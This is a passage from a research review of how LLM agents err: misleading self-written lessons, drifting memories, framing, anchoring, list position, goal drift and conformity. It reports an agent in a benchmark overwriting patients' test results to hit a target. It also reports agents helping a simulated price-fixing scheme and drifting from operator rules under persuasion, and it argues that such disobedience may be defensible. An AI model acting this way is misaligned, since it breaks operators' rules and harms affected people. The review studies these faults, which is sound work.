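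The printed examples suggest that some of the error arises when an agent reads the lesson. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the alternative backup tool "in the same run" if the first one fails. The advice was sensible, but the next session applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. All three printed lessons that misled their readers follow this pattern, though Nakayashiki did not count how often it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure "is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

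Checking whether a lesson names the worse tool could miss the harmful lessons. None of Grok 4.7's failure lessons named that tool, yet they shifted its choices, while 67% of Claude Opus 5.5's did name it and had no effect. An agent that resists a planted order can still be swayed by its own lesson. Kimi K3 never obeyed a memory item that ordered it to use the worse tool, but it chose that tool in 12.5% of cases after reading its own lesson. Nakayashiki acknowledges that no session included a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

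### False explanations of a failure

The scripted runs were short, and their records were accurate. An agent that has to explain a long failed run on its own can get even basic facts wrong. In a method called Reflexion, the agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo using this method on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with up to 15 attempts at each task.

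Fifty of the tasks required at least one reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections for those tasks mentioned the task's object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections for that task were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator restated the correct task before every attempt.

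To find out whether the false reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the memory before every attempt. The clear evidence of harm comes from two tasks, which the agent solved at the first attempt without its reflections, compared with seven and eight attempts with them. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, which Dixit and colleagues take as a sign that those tasks were too hard for the agent. But they also report that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve with the reflections in memory, which is difficult to reconcile with that reading.

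The experimenters then had a short program list the actions that had no effect and those the agent kept repeating. They added this list and the task to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, though part of this rise is unsurprising because the prompt now restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object every time without this help, though it solved only two tasks. Older models are therefore probably more prone to forgetting the task. Newer models may still misjudge why they failed, since a bare "failed" doesn't identify the cause. The agent got stuck on 4 of 23 problems when software tests identified the failing case, compared with 55 of 67 in a simulated web shop that reported only success or failure. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

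### Rewriting lessons again and again

Many systems revise their lessons after every few episodes, merging new advice into old. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising "semantic drift". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows through experiments that the loss can be large.

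In one experiment, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 of a set of puzzles without memory. The puzzles were in the style of ARC-AGI, which requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model was then given the correct solutions and updated a set of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it continued to solve all 19, even after 50 rounds.

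If puzzles are chosen because a model solved them, its score on them can only fall, so the drop from 100% may overstate the damage. A repetition with 33 puzzles and ten full runs gives a better estimate. The average success rate on a single attempt was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles cannot explain the drop of nearly 17 points between the first and tenth rounds.

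Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of the update does the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles and changed only what it could see and do when it updated its memory:

| What the update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add lessons and rewrite earlier ones | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
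| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. This suggests that rewriting is not the most damaging step, although the paper calls it that. Early mistakes seem to do most of their damage by influencing the lessons that the model writes later. Deleting lessons helped, presumably because it removed some of those mistakes.

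The lessons show two of the distortions described above, over-generalising and lost conditions. The model combined puzzles that had different rules, and did so more often when it had to write a lesson at every step. It also left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it are similar tasks, and lessons from one misled the agent on the other. Repeated practice on one family of puzzles also left the agent still able to solve exact repeats but unable to solve simple variations.

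More capable models had the same difficulty when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without memory, and with memory it solved 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%, still above its score without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. The peaks are probably a little too high, because the best score in a noisy series is partly luck.

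An agent can instead store its raw records without writing lessons from them. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all its raw records in the context, and 58–85% with lessons, depending on the method. Lessons sometimes worked better than raw records. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one lesson-writing method and at most 70% with raw records. Records also accumulate without limit, so Zhang and colleagues do not consider storing everything a lasting solution.

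### Errors that outlive the rule

Raw records can preserve an error too, if a bad lesson shaped the actions they describe. Suppose the invoice agent has a rule to start with the second tool after any server error. It follows the rule, and on most of those nights the second tool works. An engineer then deletes the rule, but the records of those nights remain. When the model next looks for lessons, it sees several successes with the second tool after server errors and writes a similar rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction:

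old rule → run → stored record → new rule

Experience-following is the tendency to repeat what a retrieved record shows, so an agent reuses a mistake stored in that record. When an agent writes its own memories, the model records the mistake anew, so removing the original does not help.

Their proposed design, Anti-Persistence, keeps runs and outcomes but never stores a rule. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar runs and uses them in one of four ways. It can read them as they are, extract useful patterns of action from the successes, write a plan based on the successes, or write warnings based on the failures. It discards whatever it has written when the task ends. To choose among these modes, the software looks at up to ten similar past tasks and calculates a score for each mode m:

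score(m) = average reward(m) + 0.5 √(ln N / nₘ)

N is the number of past tasks considered, and nₘ is how many of them used mode m. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra model call. The average gives more weight to recent and similar tasks. The second term gives a larger bonus to modes the agent has rarely tried. With ten past tasks, a mode used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38.

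Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others on household tasks, web shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows success rates averaged over the three kinds of task, with a standard agent without memory in the first column.

| Model | No memory | Runs | Rules | Both | Runs with temporary guidance |
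|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Agents did better with stored rules than with no memory in all nine combinations of model and task. Adding rules to stored runs lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by ten points but raised Gemma's by two. On the science tasks, Gemma did better with both rules and runs than with temporary guidance (56.3% against 54.1%).

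Temporary guidance performed best on average with a similar number of model calls, but its design also added a way of choosing how to use the runs. A narrower test kept this addition and varied only whether the agent stored its guidance afterwards. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings. On household tasks, the gain was 28 points for Llama 4 Scout and 3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

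The quality of the rules also matters. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. On web shopping, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the success rate of the rules-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Other systems check lessons before storing them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests whether a lesson helps on close variants of its original task and whether it does harm on cases at the edge of where it applies. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a model that did not perform the task compares four runs and proposes lessons. The system stores only the lessons that two other models approve.

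None of these comparisons shows that errors reproduce. Discarding guidance could help simply because the agent stops rereading a harmful rule. For direct evidence, Wang and colleagues traced the origins of stored rules. They flagged a rule as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from runs that had a flagged rule in their context, by as much as 55 percentage points.

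This is an association, as they acknowledge, and task difficulty could explain it. A harmless rule that the software retrieves mainly for hard tasks will be flagged, and a new rule written from those tasks may be too. They also do not report how many rules each group contained. Error reproduction is plausible, and nothing in the design of most memory systems would prevent it, but nobody has yet shown that it causes a measurable share of agents' errors.

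### Prejudice in stored conversations

Users' opinions can also enter a memory store. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges with each of six models, using three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). The user asked ordinary exam questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a stereotype in passing. In one template, an older colleague fails at a task because he is "stuck in old ways" and a younger one solves it easily.

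Every 20 exchanges, the experimenters tested the agent with a benchmark of 3,776 decisions, such as estimating a salary or judging whether someone will repay a loan. The descriptions differed only in a characteristic like age, race or religion. Bias was the spread of the average scores s₁ to s_K given to the K groups:

bias = √( (1/K) Σ (sₖ − s̄)² )

Here s̄ is the mean over the groups. If three groups with identical qualifications receive average scores of 50, 50 and 44, the bias is 2.8 points. If all three receive the same average score, the bias is 0.

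When 30% of the questions contained stereotypes, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose over 80 exchanges by 5.7 points with the Mem0 memory system, 2.3 with LangMem and 1.7 with Letta. The bias of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. When the experimenters introduced only one kind of stereotype, about 70% of the measurements of other biases rose, compared with about half expected by chance. Stereotypes about age, however, often reduced the other biases.

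The user kept supplying new stereotypes, and the agent's test decisions never entered its memory, so the rise in bias shows the effect of accumulated prejudiced remarks more than self-reinforcing bias. Some of the models' initial biases were also far larger than any increase from the memories. Before the first exchange, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave people with high incomes an average score of 90 for credit and trust, and gave otherwise identical people with low incomes an average of 49.

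Labelling the stored remarks can reduce their influence. Ma and colleagues had a separate model, which did not share the agent's memory, attach a warning to any memory that seemed prejudiced. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the checker, the agent's bias rose 43–55% less than without the warnings. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the increase was 20% smaller for LangMem and slightly larger for the other two memory systems.

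## How do wording, first offers and order in a prompt shift an agent's choices?

A misleading lesson can affect a decision only once the software has copied it into the context, and the rest of the context affects the model in the same way. The wording of the instructions and tool descriptions, the first offer in a negotiation, and the order of the options can each change an agent's choice even when the facts of the case stay the same.

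### From context to choice

A language model computes a score for every possible continuation of the text it has read, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For an agent choosing among options with scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of option i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Chergui and colleagues model the effect of a prompt as an addition to these scores:

new scores = z + βs

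Here s marks which options the wording favours, and β is the strength of the push. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If the wording adds 1 to the first option's score, the chances become 73% and 27%, because e/(e + 1) = 0.73. The same push has much less effect when the scores are far apart. It raises the chance of an option that starts 4 points behind from 2% to 5%. Some agents run at temperature zero, which means they always take the top-scoring option. A push towards the lower-scoring option then has no effect until it exceeds the gap between the scores, and beyond that it reverses the choice every time.

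Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured such a push by offering pairs of equivalent tools to two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Four phrases of uncheckable praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the praised tool's share of choices from about 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. In the formula, this adds about 3.1 to the tool's score for nano and 2.3 for mini.

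The praise also made nano more likely to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, such as 3 recipients for an e-mail to 120 people, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise, so praise apparently cannot outweigh that kind of mismatch.

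The formula does not show whether a push is an error. Sensitivity to wording is an error when the task gives no reason for the change in choice. An instruction to choose the cheapest tool also raises some scores, but the agent should follow it. New information should change choices too. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be evidence of quality, so *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) separates claims that carry information from rewordings that leave the information unchanged.

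### Gains and losses

Two descriptions of the same fact, such as "20% free" and "80% used", give an agent no such reason to choose differently. Chergui and colleagues did not test whether agents do so anyway, which would be a framing effect, but they borrowed a formula for the effect from prospect theory. In this psychological account, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before.

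Changing only the reference point can reverse a choice, as in a classic problem where an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Suppose the size of a gain or loss in value grows with the square root of the number of lives. If outcomes are counted as lives saved, the certain option is worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. If they are counted as deaths, the certain option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −⅔ × √600 = −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value.

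In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models this problem and three similar ones, each in both wordings. In some runs, a model could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards with details about the options. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option when the text described losses rather than gains.

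| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap shrank for every model at two cards, but this may overstate the benefit of reading more. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which favored the safe option under either wording, and the prompt format also changed. All six models are older and answered without extended reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which conversational models responded to the frame and reasoning models did not.

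Buecheler and colleagues tested framing in a shopping task. A model had to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications. One was listed with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The experimenters then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, GPT-4o reached that point at a premium of about 22%. For coffee machines, it still chose the first product more often at 26%, the highest premium tested. The headphone premium was 9% for Claude Haiku, 8% for Claude Sonnet, 2% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

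Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o, so the positive or negative wording seems to matter more than the number format. The premiums are rough estimates because they come from one pair of sentences and six pairs of products in each category. Rephrasing the task changed the premiums for the strongest claims by up to eight points.

Framing can also affect whether an agent goes along with misconduct. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, ran a bank's silver-trading desk in a simulation based on a real price-fixing case. Another bank's agent asked it six times per episode to help move the price, and each wording ran for ten episodes. The model traded in the requested direction 5% of the time when requests were neutral, 10% when they stressed gains ("If it drops, we both come out ahead"), and 25% when they stressed losses ("If it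 stays up here, we're both underwater").

Comparing loss wording with gain wording is the cleaner test of framing, because the neutral requests had no added sentence. Across these two wordings and two variants that also stressed the agent's responsibility, the rate was 15 points higher with loss wording than with gain wording. The difference was largest at the first two requests. Every episode used the same order, so the difference may have shrunk because of repetition or because the later requests were harder to go along with.

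Other tests found little or no framing effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings of the classic problem. A gap of about 62 points appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests the model was reproducing a result it had learned about. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested similar rewordings on agents bidding in auctions. Gain wording had small and inconsistent effects, and loss wording made the agents underbid more. Describing how payoffs depended on bids was more useful than either.

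*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that wording itself causes some of these shifts. Stating the same probability as a loss rather than a gain changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32% of 6,644 cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". When the experimenters first converted the probabilities to a standard form, the rate of change fell from 34% to 7%.

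### First offers

Chergui and colleagues write a choice pulled towards an early number or proposal, the anchor, as

a* = the a that maximises U(a) − γ · d(a, a₀)

U(a) is the usefulness of choice a, d(a, a₀) is its distance from the anchor a₀, and γ is the strength of the anchor's pull. Suppose a network service works best with 30 MHz of bandwidth, and usefulness falls with the square of the distance from 30 MHz. If d is a squared distance too, the agent chooses (30 + γa₀)/(1 + γ). With an anchor of 40 MHz, it asks for 32 MHz when γ is 0.25 and 35 MHz when γ is 1.

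In several experiments with negotiating agents, the first offer pulled the final price toward it, an effect called anchoring. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a seller's opening price of 550 generally led to a higher final price than one of 520, and the average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) repeated an older anchoring test on the frontier models of its time, using 100 games in which a model bargained against itself, and still found the effect, including at temperatures of 0 and 1. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), prompts instructed some sellers to use an anchor, and a reasoning model was less susceptible to it than other models.

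Such results can occur without the opening number distorting anyone's judgement. If a seller opens at 550, a buyer opens at 400 and both concede in equal steps, they meet at 475. If the seller opens at 520 instead, they meet at 460. An opening price can also reveal something about what the seller will accept, in which case the buyer should take it into account.

### The bandwidth negotiation

The same difficulty affects Chergui and colleagues' own anchoring experiment, the simulation in which two agents, each running on a one-billion-parameter model, divide 60 MHz between a broadband and a low-delay service. Before each proposal, a simulator called a digital twin predicts the delay and energy use it would cause. Over 200 trials, the experimenters compared two kinds of first offer. The fixed offer was the minimum bandwidth that the simulator calculated would meet the service's delay limit,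 and the randomised offer was drawn from a probability distribution.

The fixed offers saved about 12% of energy. With randomised offers, the median saving was about 17.5% and the highest was 25%. Both kinds of offer kept the two services within their delay limits. The broadband service, which tolerates 50 milliseconds, had delays of about 10 milliseconds with fixed offers and up to 25 with randomised ones. The energy savings came from giving up some of the bandwidth this service had been using but didn't need.

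Chergui and colleagues attribute the gain to removing the influence of a rigid anchor. A simpler explanation, suggested by their printed code, is that the randomised offers were usually lower. The code divides the calculated minimum by 1.05 to remove a safety margin, then draws a random offer around the result. For the low-delay service, the offer is between 85% and 110% of that figure and is most likely to be near 98%. For the broadband service, it is between 60% and 110% and is most likely to be near 90%. By these formulas, about nine in ten broadband offers and nearly all low-delay offers fall below the fixed offer. The typical random offer is about 15% lower for broadband and 7% lower for the low-delay service.

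The model also did not choose the randomised first offer. The prompt contains an instruction to propose exactly the supplied number, and the code then returns that number itself. In later rounds, a formula sets the direction and size of each step, which the model receives as context. The negotiation ends as soon as the two proposals fit within 60 MHz and both services score above a threshold. If generous fixed offers already meet these conditions, the agents stop without looking for a more economical division.

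The result is therefore only weak evidence that the language model anchors, though it is good evidence that the starting point matters in this negotiation procedure. A fixed offer set 15% lower might have saved as much energy as the random ones. To test the model's own anchoring, an experimenter would keep the average first offer the same in both groups and let the model choose its counteroffers.

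### Position in a list

The order in which options are listed can influence an agent's choice even without numbers or persuasive words. For example, models nearly always took the first of two equivalent tools for placing an order. The two models in Wang's study chose the first tool in about 86% of trials with identical listings. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool in only 21% of trials.

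Order no longer affected nano's choices when one tool covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool with too small a numeric limit was also the one praised, nano strongly favoured whichever tool came second. A fixed bonus for first place cannot produce that reversal, so the additive formula is only a first approximation.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied how product order affects agents' choices on a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions and varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, using 500 random pages for each of eight product categories. They fitted the score formula above to the choices of three models, with a separate addition to the score for each row and column.

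For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.22 to a product's score and being in the second column added 0.56, compared with the bottom right corner. If the model chose a product 4.5% of the time in that corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the second column of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left corner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right-hand columns. Strong position effects remained when the experimenters replaced the page with a plain text list or told the agent to ignore position. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top.

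On a shopping page with eight products, placement in a higher row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Buecheler and colleagues, by contrast, found that being listed first of two products offset a price difference of at most about 3% for models that were highly sensitive to price. The study designs probably explain much of the difference. Buecheler and colleagues used products that differed only in price, which left a clear basis for choosing, whereas the products on the shopping page also differed in brand, rating and reviews.

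Experimenters can separate the effect of position from that of content by rotating the list, as *BiasBusters* did by running each query five times with five tools in different orders. But averaging the results across orders can hide a position bias. Buecheler and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the first of two products will choose each of them half the time, which looks like indifference. A deployed agent usually reads the list in only one order, so its position bias doesn't average out.

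The order in which proposals arrive can also affect an agent's choice. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites the Magentic Marketplace study, in which agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that a fast response had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one.

### Instructions that crowd out other aims

An instruction should change an agent's behaviour, but it can change more than its author intended. An agent that neglects other aims may simply be following its instructions, as with the prompt to maximise throughput at all costs. That explanation is harder to defend when the agent's actions break rules given in the same context.

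*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios. In one, the system prompt limited recruitment for a clinical trial to patients who met the medical criteria, while the user demanded at least 50 invitations a day. Only 30 patients qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 as having "data entry errors" and overwrote their test results.

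A panel of four models judged runs from 12 models and found deliberate violations in 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20) of each model's runs, with GPT-5.5 at 21%. Each scenario had one version that demanded the agent meet a target and another that only gave it an incentive to. Replacing the demand with an incentive lowered the average violation rate only slightly, from 33% to 29%, and three models violated more often with the incentive. Every version included the target, so the experiment does not show how many violations the target caused. Some of the simulated workplaces also had loopholes built in on purpose.

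### Goals that drift during a long task

During a long task, an agent may encounter a competing aim and gradually depart from the goal in its system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report*. Their agents managed an investment fund with a goal such as maximising profit, then received e-mails and news stories containing arguments for cutting carbon emissions, but no instruction to change their goal. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks matching the original goal, compared with a run without such pressure.

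When the prompt only stated the profit goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is complete drift. Drift fell significantly when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a strongly worded goal. GPT-4o-mini still drifted, but seven newer models and variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Some of the newer models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, which suggests that past actions in the context can influence an agent more than arguments do.

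In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models, acting as coding agents, 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule in the system prompt and code comments containing arguments against that rule. One rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise in violations. GPT-5 mini did not drift in this way under the opposite rule, which put security first.

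It is debatable whether GPT-5 mini made an error. The model disobeyed its operator, but an engineer who kept reading colleagues' warnings about a security risk might also stop and object. The change is clearly a fault if the operator had already weighed the risk and the comments contained nothing new. A sensible agent could report the conflict instead of silently choosing a side.

Menon and colleagues also tested directly conflicting instructions by giving agents a profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message asking for lower emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually followed the user. Which behavior is right depends on whether the user had the authority to change the goal.

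In another test, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with an emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. The agents that kept pursuing profit were too insensitive to wording, because their behaviour should have changed with the instruction.

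## When do messages from other agents override an agent's own judgement?

Menon and colleagues found that some models drifted from their goal after taking over a run in which another agent had drifted. Agents that work in groups constantly read what others have done, in the form of proposals, votes or counts of earlier choices. An agent is often right to follow the others, because they may have read a log or run a test that it has not. Conformity, which means changing an answer towards what other agents say, is an error only when the change is larger than their answers justify as evidence.

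### How sensible agents can all follow a mistake

A group can make the wrong choice even if every member weighs the evidence correctly. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992 with economic models of cascades, in which later agents follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence.

Suppose a company's agents choose in turn between two invoice tools, A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Each agent runs a private test that points to the better tool 70% of the time. The agent also sees earlier agents' choices but not their test results, and if its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

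The first agent chooses whatever its test favours. The second agent also follows its own test, even if the two tests disagree, because the evidence is then tied. The first two choices therefore always reveal two tests. If both agents chose A, the third rationally chooses A even if its own test favours B, because A leads by two tests to one. Later agents can't infer the third agent's test from its choice, so the fourth agent and every agent after it are in the same position as the third. If the first two agents disagree, their tests cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

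Both of the first two tests are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the process restarts, so the chance that the sequence eventually locks onto the worse tool is

P(wrong) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155

The lock usually comes early. After ten agents, only 1.3% of sequences are still open.

Each follower is right 84.5% of the time instead of 70%, but the group learns nothing more once the cascade starts. A cascade of any length is wrong about as often as a majority of five independent votes, which is wrong 16.3% of the time, while a majority of 101 independent votes is wrong about once in 75,000 cases.

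A cascade among rational agents is also fragile. A thousand matching choices provide only as much evidence as two tests, or odds of 5.4 to 1, so an agent with a contrary test that is 90% reliable (9 to 1) should follow its own test. An agent that mistakes each choice for separate evidence would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1 after only ten matching choices and would ignore its test. People tend to err in the other direction. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a review of cascade experiments by Weizsäcker, who found that people follow their private information more often than is best for them.

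### How much weight one contrary answer gets

The simplest test of whether a model over-weights other agents uses a single adviser of known reliability. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. A second prompt then reported that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. This adviser did not exist, but the stated accuracy determines how far the model's confidence should move. If the model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees, its new confidence should be

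p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, Bayes' rule says its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep the answer. Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. In the example, overreacting to the disagreement by that much would lower the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would switch answers.

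An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not affect an agent's answer. Yet Gemma switched its answer more than half the time when such an adviser disagreed, unless Gemma's initial confidence was above about 0.77. Some of those switches would have happened without the advice, since an uncertain model may answer differently on a second try.

In these trials, the experimenters hid the model's first answer from it, and opposing advice changed that answer in 85% of cases. When the answer stayed visible, the rate fell to 39%. But seeing its own answer also made the model overconfident by 21 percentage points when it received no advice, so the lower rate came partly from a second error that offset the model's tendency to give in to advice.

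### Majorities that are wrong

Several agents that agree may deserve more weight than one, and a model also has to judge how reliable they are. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted agents answered first and the tested model answered last. The experimenters compared its answers with those it gave alone, under four protocols:

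- Correct guidance: the other agents give the right answer.
- Wrong guidance: they all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: they answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong.
- Doubt: they answer the earlier questions wrongly and then get the last one right.

Of the questions they could answer correctly alone, five large models from 2024 got an average of 23.5% wrong under wrong guidance, 31.3% under trust and 47.2% under doubt. Weng and colleagues count all three as conformity, but the losses under doubt look more like the opposite, because the models rejected the group's correct answer even though they had reached it alone. A source's bad record justifies suspicion, but not abandoning a sound answer because the source agrees with it. The experiment had no neutral baseline of equal length, so the figures also include any answers that changed only because the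 prompt was longer.

Breaking up the majority helped in some cases and hurt in others. Llama3-70B's losses under doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six agents agreed, but a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's losses under trust from about 30% to 40%. Instructions also had mixed effects. Asking the model to double-check the answer cut Llama3-70B's losses under trust from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

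Asking a model why it changed its answer is a poor way to detect conformity. In a sample of cases where models had followed other agents, Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260.

A model might follow a majority because it treats the others as better informed, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because the context suggests that disagreeing has negative consequences, which they call normative conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using a question with no right answer. Each of six models took part in a meeting of 20 that had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and stated that other participants preferred the alternative.

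Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 did not, but it followed them more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the group would go on working together. A named ballot gives no information about which fruit suits the room, so these shifts cannot be learning. The models may instead have taken the mention of evaluation as a hint about what the operator wanted. When the prompt said that the others had already seen the room, which is a good reason to listen to them, five of the six followed more often. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

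### Group labels and credentials

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied who the other participants were and held constant the consequences of disagreeing, which Bito and colleagues had changed. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models questions on line lengths, science and logic, along with a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. Without group labels, the models conformed, giving up their own answer for the wrong one, in 13.3% of trials.

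The experimenters then described the other participants as members of the model's own group or of another group. They used three kinds of grouping: AI systems and humans, model families, and an arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". In some trials, an additional participant, called the ally, gave the correct answer. The table shows conformity averaged over the three kinds of grouping.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
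|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Own group, with step-by-step reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
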